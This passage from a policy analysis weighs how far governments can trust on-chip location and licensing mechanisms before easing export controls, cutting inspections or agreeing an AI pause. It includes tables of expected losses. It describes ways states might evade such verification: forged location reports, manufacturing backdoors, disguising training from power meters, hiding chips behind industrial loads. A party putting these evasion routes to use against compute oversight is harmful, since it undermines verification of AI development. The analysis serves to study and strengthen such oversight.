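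| Whether the government can undo it | It can stop new sales but not recall chips | It can send inspectors within weeks, but recruiting informants takes years | It can restart within months, but may not regain its lead |

The percentages are guesses. The months come from the earlier examples for each effect, counting each chip as one H100. If 50,000 extra diverted chips a year all went to a research programme that already had one million, the programme would have 15% more computing power after three years. Under the square-root rule, it would then be working 7% faster and would have gained 1.3 months by that point. The inspections example assumes that forgers divert 50,000 chips a year for 2.5 years before anyone finds them, instead of for three months. The pause example assumes that the rival secretly works at a fifth of its normal speed while the other side stands still.

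The figures for exports and inspections are probably too high, since diverted chips would not all reach one programme and the programme would be growing anyway. But they are not absurd. Grunewald estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips made up "between a tenth and a half" of China's capacity to train AI models, according to AI Frontiers. By the square-root rule, losing those chips would slow China by 5% to 29%, or 0.6 to 3.5 months a year. That range covers all smuggling, most of which had nothing to do with trust in chip mechanisms. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that a shortage of computing power is what limits their ability to keep up. If so, each diverted chip matters more than the square-root rule implies.

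### Reasons for the ratings

Governments have so far moved many more chips for commercial and diplomatic reasons than they are likely to move because of a location check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the decision to allow H200 sales gives China access to more high-end chips. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November to go to mainland China. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That stockpile is 12 times the number of extra chips diverted in a year in the middle case for exports.

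O'Gara and colleagues think a government might need "extremely high" confidence in chip mechanisms before it rolled back existing controls. They find it more plausible that such mechanisms would keep a government from extending controls to more countries. This is still reliance, though it is hard to observe, and it is the main reason for putting the chance as high as 30%.

Cutting inspections gets the highest rating because an official can do it by sending inspectors elsewhere, without a new law or an announcement. The rating isn't higher because the United States is currently trying to hire more inspectors. A pause needs two rival governments to agree, and the technology to verify it mostly isn't ready, so 5% may be too high.

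How long a break stays hidden depends on evidence from outside the chips and on what officials do with it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised the secure hardware, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. Officials with good reason to suspect a forgery could therefore take months to decide how to respond.

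Under a pause, power meters might reveal a cheat sooner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a meter can detect disguised training. The method examines electricity use in 300-second windows, 288 a day. An honest facility sets off the detector in about 1% of windows, or three times a day. If a disguised run set it off in 5% of windows, or 14 times a day, the difference would soon become obvious. The method withstood most ways of disguising a run, and the few that hampered it made training slower or less efficient. But the most successful one, varying the work, produced 25 runs that the test would never flag, however long monitoring continued. The method also requires a trustworthy meter at the site, so it can't detect training at a site nobody knows about.

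If the mechanism is broken, multiplying the chance of each step by the loss it would cause gives an expected loss of 0.4 months for exports, 0.7 for inspections and 0.4 for a pause. The loss from inspections is slightly larger than the other two, which is surprising given how little attention inspections get in this debate. But the order is sensitive to the assumptions. A pause would have the largest expected loss if its chance rose from 5% to about 9%, or if the rival could secretly use about 135,000 H100-equivalents instead of 40,000.

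### The thresholds with illustrative values

The ratings show where the largest losses might come from, but not how reliable a mechanism has to be before a government should trust it. Working that out requires putting values for *D* (the benefit without relaxing), *R* (the extra benefit from relaxing) and *H* (the reliance harm) into the two thresholds.

| | *D* | *R* | *H* | Relax only if the chance of a secret break is below | Worse than no mechanism if it is above |
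|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easing export controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 40% |
| Cutting inspections and intelligence | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 17% | 55% |
| Pausing AI development | 0 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 20% |

All nine values are the author's assumptions, and no study has measured them. A pause yields nothing unless the parties rely on the mechanism, so its *D* is zero, which makes its two thresholds the same.

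The worked examples help show whether the table's values are reasonable. For exports, an *H* three times as large as *R* fits the middle case if each diverted chip does about $770,000 of harm. That case would also make *D* about 4 instead of the table's 1, which would raise the break-even probability to 63%. The table uses the lower value because the middle case assumes that a working check stops 90% of diversion, and nobody knows whether a real one would come close.

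The *R* of 0.2 for inspections is probably too high. If one unit is worth the $12.5 billion of extra exports in the middle case, 0.2 is $2.5 billion, more than five times the whole budget that the Bureau of Industry and Security has requested. Saving that entire budget would put *R* at 0.036 and the relaxation threshold below 4%. Only savings on intelligence collection could bring *R* near 0.2. The *H* of 1 may be too low. Based on the months in the first table, it would be about 2.5, on the optimistic assumption that inspectors at full strength would find a forger within three months.

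Aarne and Petrie's game gave a pause threshold of about 38% for a government with even odds of winning an open race. The 20% in the table corresponds to a government that thinks it has a 61% chance of winning and so has more to lose by stopping.

#### What reverses the ranking

The next table doubles and halves each value in turn. Each cell gives the relaxation threshold and then the break-even probability.

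| Change | Export controls | Inspections and intelligence | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 40% | 17%, 55% | 20%, 20% |
| *D* doubled | 25%, 50% | 17%, 69% | 20%, 20% |
| *D* halved | 25%, 33% | 17%, 41% | 20%, 20% |
| *R* doubled | 40%, 50% | 29%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| *R* halved | 14%, 33% | 9%, 52% | 11%, 11% |
| *H* doubled | 14%, 25% | 9%, 38% | 11%, 11% |
| *H* halved | 40%, 57% | 29%, 71% | 33%, 33% |

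A pause has the lowest break-even probability no matter which single value changes. The order of exports and inspections is less robust, because halving *H* for exports or doubling it for inspections swaps them.

The relaxation thresholds start so close together that one change can put any of the three first or last, so their order is not very informative. None of them rises above 40% anywhere in the table, and most are below 30%, so a mechanism that a rival has a 50% chance of secretly defeating is not good enough for any of the three.

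Believing that an open race is more dangerous can move the pause from the bottom of the ranking to the top. In the game, an open race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With even odds in the race, a 25% chance of catastrophe raises the threshold for a pause to 51%, a 50% chance raises it to 72%, and a 75% chance raises it to 94%. The rival must think the danger is smaller, or it would have no reason to cheat. These figures are for a rival whose slow secret programme is much safer than a race. If the programme were just as dangerous, the 94% would fall only to 84%. Disagreements about whether to accept a pause with imperfect verification may therefore depend more on how dangerous people think the race is than on the security of chips.

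### How the effects add to each other

The discussion so far has treated the three effects separately. But a government that trusts its mechanism enough to ease export controls will probably rely on it for other decisions too, and each of these decisions makes the others more dangerous.

Diverted chips can become covert compute. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. This is evidence that restricted chips can reach the state, but 56 chips are far too few to train a frontier system, so it is not evidence of a hidden programme. To build such a programme, a state would still have to gather tens of thousands of chips from commercial users.

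Fewer inspections give a hidden programme more time. Parshall considers an evader who hides "islands" of chips behind the electricity meters of large industrial sites. An island of 2,000 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than 1,000 American sites use enough power for that to be under a fifth of their load. If there were 1,000 such sites and ten of them each hid an island, for a total of 20,000 chips, inspectors would have to visit about 260 sites at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With half as many visits the chance would be 75%, and with a tenth as many it would be 23%.

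Intelligence gathering matters most where electricity records would miss a site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. A site with its own reactor would not appear in a power company's records. Spies, whistleblowers and interviews could still reveal it, and Scher and Thiergart think these methods could be ready in less than a year. But they take much longer to rebuild in a closed country once a government has let them lapse.

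#### One combined case

Suppose a government eases export controls for three years because of clean location reports, and smugglers divert 150,000 extra chips. The government also cuts inspections and intelligence. It then agrees to a pause with a rival that has learned to forge the reports from its own chips. The rival could have hidden 40,000 H100-equivalents anyway, and it collects 60,000 of the extra chips. The government takes 24 months to discover the cheating, instead of the 12 it would have taken with its old level of intelligence.

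| Where the government relied on the mechanism | H100-equivalents used secretly | Time to discovery | Rival's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 40,000 | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| Pause and exports | 100,000 | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| Pause and inspections | 40,000 | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| All three | 100,000 | 24 months | 7.6 months |

A government that started three months ahead would still be slightly ahead if it had relied on the mechanism only for the pause. If it had relied on the mechanism for all three purposes, it would be 4.6 months behind, a total loss of 7.6 months. The separate effects add up to 6.2 months of that loss. The other 1.4 months arise because the extra chips also run for the extra year.

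This comparison counts the diverted chips only as additional computing power and the cuts to inspections only as additional time. Adding the earlier 1.1 months for inspections would count the same delay twice. The extra chips may also have given the rival a gain of up to 1.3 months before the pause began. This gain is separate because the chips were doing different work in a different period, so the total could reach 8.9 months.

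A single mechanism has a single *D*, even if a government relies on it in three ways, so the three uses have to be put on one scale before calculating the thresholds. Going by the months in the first table, a unit in the pause row is worth about four units in the other rows. On that scale, *D* = 1, *R* = 5.2 and *H* = 20, which gives thresholds of 21% and 24%. If compounding adds a fifth to *H*, the thresholds fall to 18% and 21%. The pause accounts for most of the total, so a government that relies on one mechanism for all three uses should judge it by roughly the standard it would use for a pause.

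If all three kinds of reliance depend on the same key, a 20% chance of a secret break is a 20% chance that all three fail together, so the chances do not multiply.

Inspections also affect whether a break is secret. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival can defeat the mechanism, and that inspectors and spies would find out half the time. There is then a 15% chance of a secret break, a 15% chance of an open one and a 70% chance that the mechanism works. Easing export controls is worthwhile in this case, because the expected benefit is 0.70 and the expected harm is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. Without inspectors and spies, the expected harm rises to 0.90 and easing controls is no longer worthwhile. The same is true of a pause, which has an expected benefit of 0.70 and an expected harm that rises from 0.60 to 1.20. Cutting the human checks can therefore remove the justification for the other two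 steps, even if the chips stay the same.

### How likely a secret break is

Nobody appears to have published a probability that a state could secretly defeat the safeguards on AI chips. The closest to an expert estimate is Baker and colleagues' judgement that, without much more research and infrastructure, mechanisms on or attached to chips "will likely be circumventable". If "likely" means more than 50%, that exceeds every threshold in the table of illustrative values except the 55% for inspections.

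But for a secret break, the state must circumvent the mechanism, do so on enough chips to matter, and go unnoticed. If the chances of these are 60%, 50% and 70%, the chance of a secret break is 21%, which is close to several of the thresholds. Pessimistic estimates of 90%, 80% and 80% would give 58%, while optimistic estimates of 40%, 30% and 50% would give 6%. All of these numbers are invented, but each seems defensible on the public evidence.

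There is a reasonable argument for the lower figures. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of experts to find a flaw that works on all its chips, but that state has openly abandoned a treaty. A state cheating in secret has to use a much smaller team.

Ansari is more worried about a backdoor inserted while the chips are being designed or made, because it would spread through a whole production run and almost completely remove the obstacle of scale. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes licensing circuits inside chips, would counter this by checking the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. The paper also lists flaws in the cryptography itself, which could let an attacker produce valid licences. That possibility is harder to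 dismiss as remote after the December 2026 announcement.

The same paper shows that designers promise much less protection against states than against criminals. The main attacker in the paper is a secret project with about $1 billion and no state backing. A state appears only in the "ambitious" version, where it attacks the chips openly. A state working in secret falls somewhere between these two cases.

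Once engineers have tested a mechanism properly, the chance that an ordinary smuggler has secretly broken it could plausibly be well below 17%. For a state, no public evidence puts that chance below 25% with today's mechanisms. A government could therefore have good grounds to relax a rule aimed at small smugglers but none to relax one aimed at a rival power. However, the two are hard to separate, because a rival power can buy through the same small companies.

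### The cost of refusing a mechanism that works

Fear of a hidden break can also lead a government to reject something useful. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argues that the Chip Security Act risks "doing more harm than good" because tracking would burden honest American firms, create new targets for hackers and do little to stop sophisticated smugglers. Hoefer also objects that users can easily route location signals through proxy networks. This works against checks that rely on network addresses, but under a ping-based check the detour delays the reply and makes the chip look further away. To make the chip look closer, a smuggler needs its key. James Petrie, one of the designers of flexHEGs, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip and is very difficult to remove.

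Hoefer's point about the burden is stronger, and false alarms would add to that burden, but it still looks modest next to the likely benefit. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, does not expect the update to be much work for Nvidia, and AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

Suppose a government keeps its old export rules. In the middle case, a working location check reduces diversion from 50,000 chips a year to 5,000, so refusing a check that works means 45,000 more diverted chips a year. Even with a 40% chance that the check is secretly broken, refusing it means an expected 27,000 more. Adopting the check causes no reliance harm, because the government has given nothing up. IAPS argues more generally that a mechanism can be valuable even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

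Keeping export controls strict after installing the mechanism also has a downside. Baker and colleagues observe that bans on whole countries block harmless uses of AI chips along with military ones, and that verification could let American companies earn more without giving up the security the bans are for. With the illustrative values and a 10% chance of a secret break, installing the mechanism and easing export controls is worth 1.5, compared with 0.9 for installing it and keeping the old rules. A government that keeps the old rules therefore loses 0.6, which is $7.5 billion a year if a unit is worth $12.5 billion. The two policies are worth the same at a 25% chance of a secret break, and above that keeping the old rules is better.

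A pause has no such middle course. At a 10% chance of a secret break, accepting the pause is worth 0.5 and refusing it is worth 0. At a 30% chance, accepting is worth −0.5. On these values, refusing at 10% is about as bad a mistake as accepting at 30%, so a government cannot make itself safe by always refusing. If it believes an open race is very likely to end in catastrophe, wrongly refusing is a much worse mistake than wrongly accepting.

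Refusals also differ in how long their effects last. A government that declines to rely on a mechanism this year can change its mind next year, but if it declines to fund development, the hardware may still be several years away when it wants an agreement. Harack and colleagues argue that investment in verification now shapes which agreements will be politically possible later.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake by treating a mechanism that works in ordinary use as if it had withstood an attack. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Chip Security Act, describes location verification as "proven technology". CSET would instead start with a testing period in which companies could try different methods, and would have an independent operator certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. During that period, the government could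 pay outside teams to attack the chips while it kept its other precautions. It would lose little if the attacks succeeded, and if they failed it would at last have some evidence that the chance of a secret break is below 25%, though a rival's laboratory might still have tried harder.
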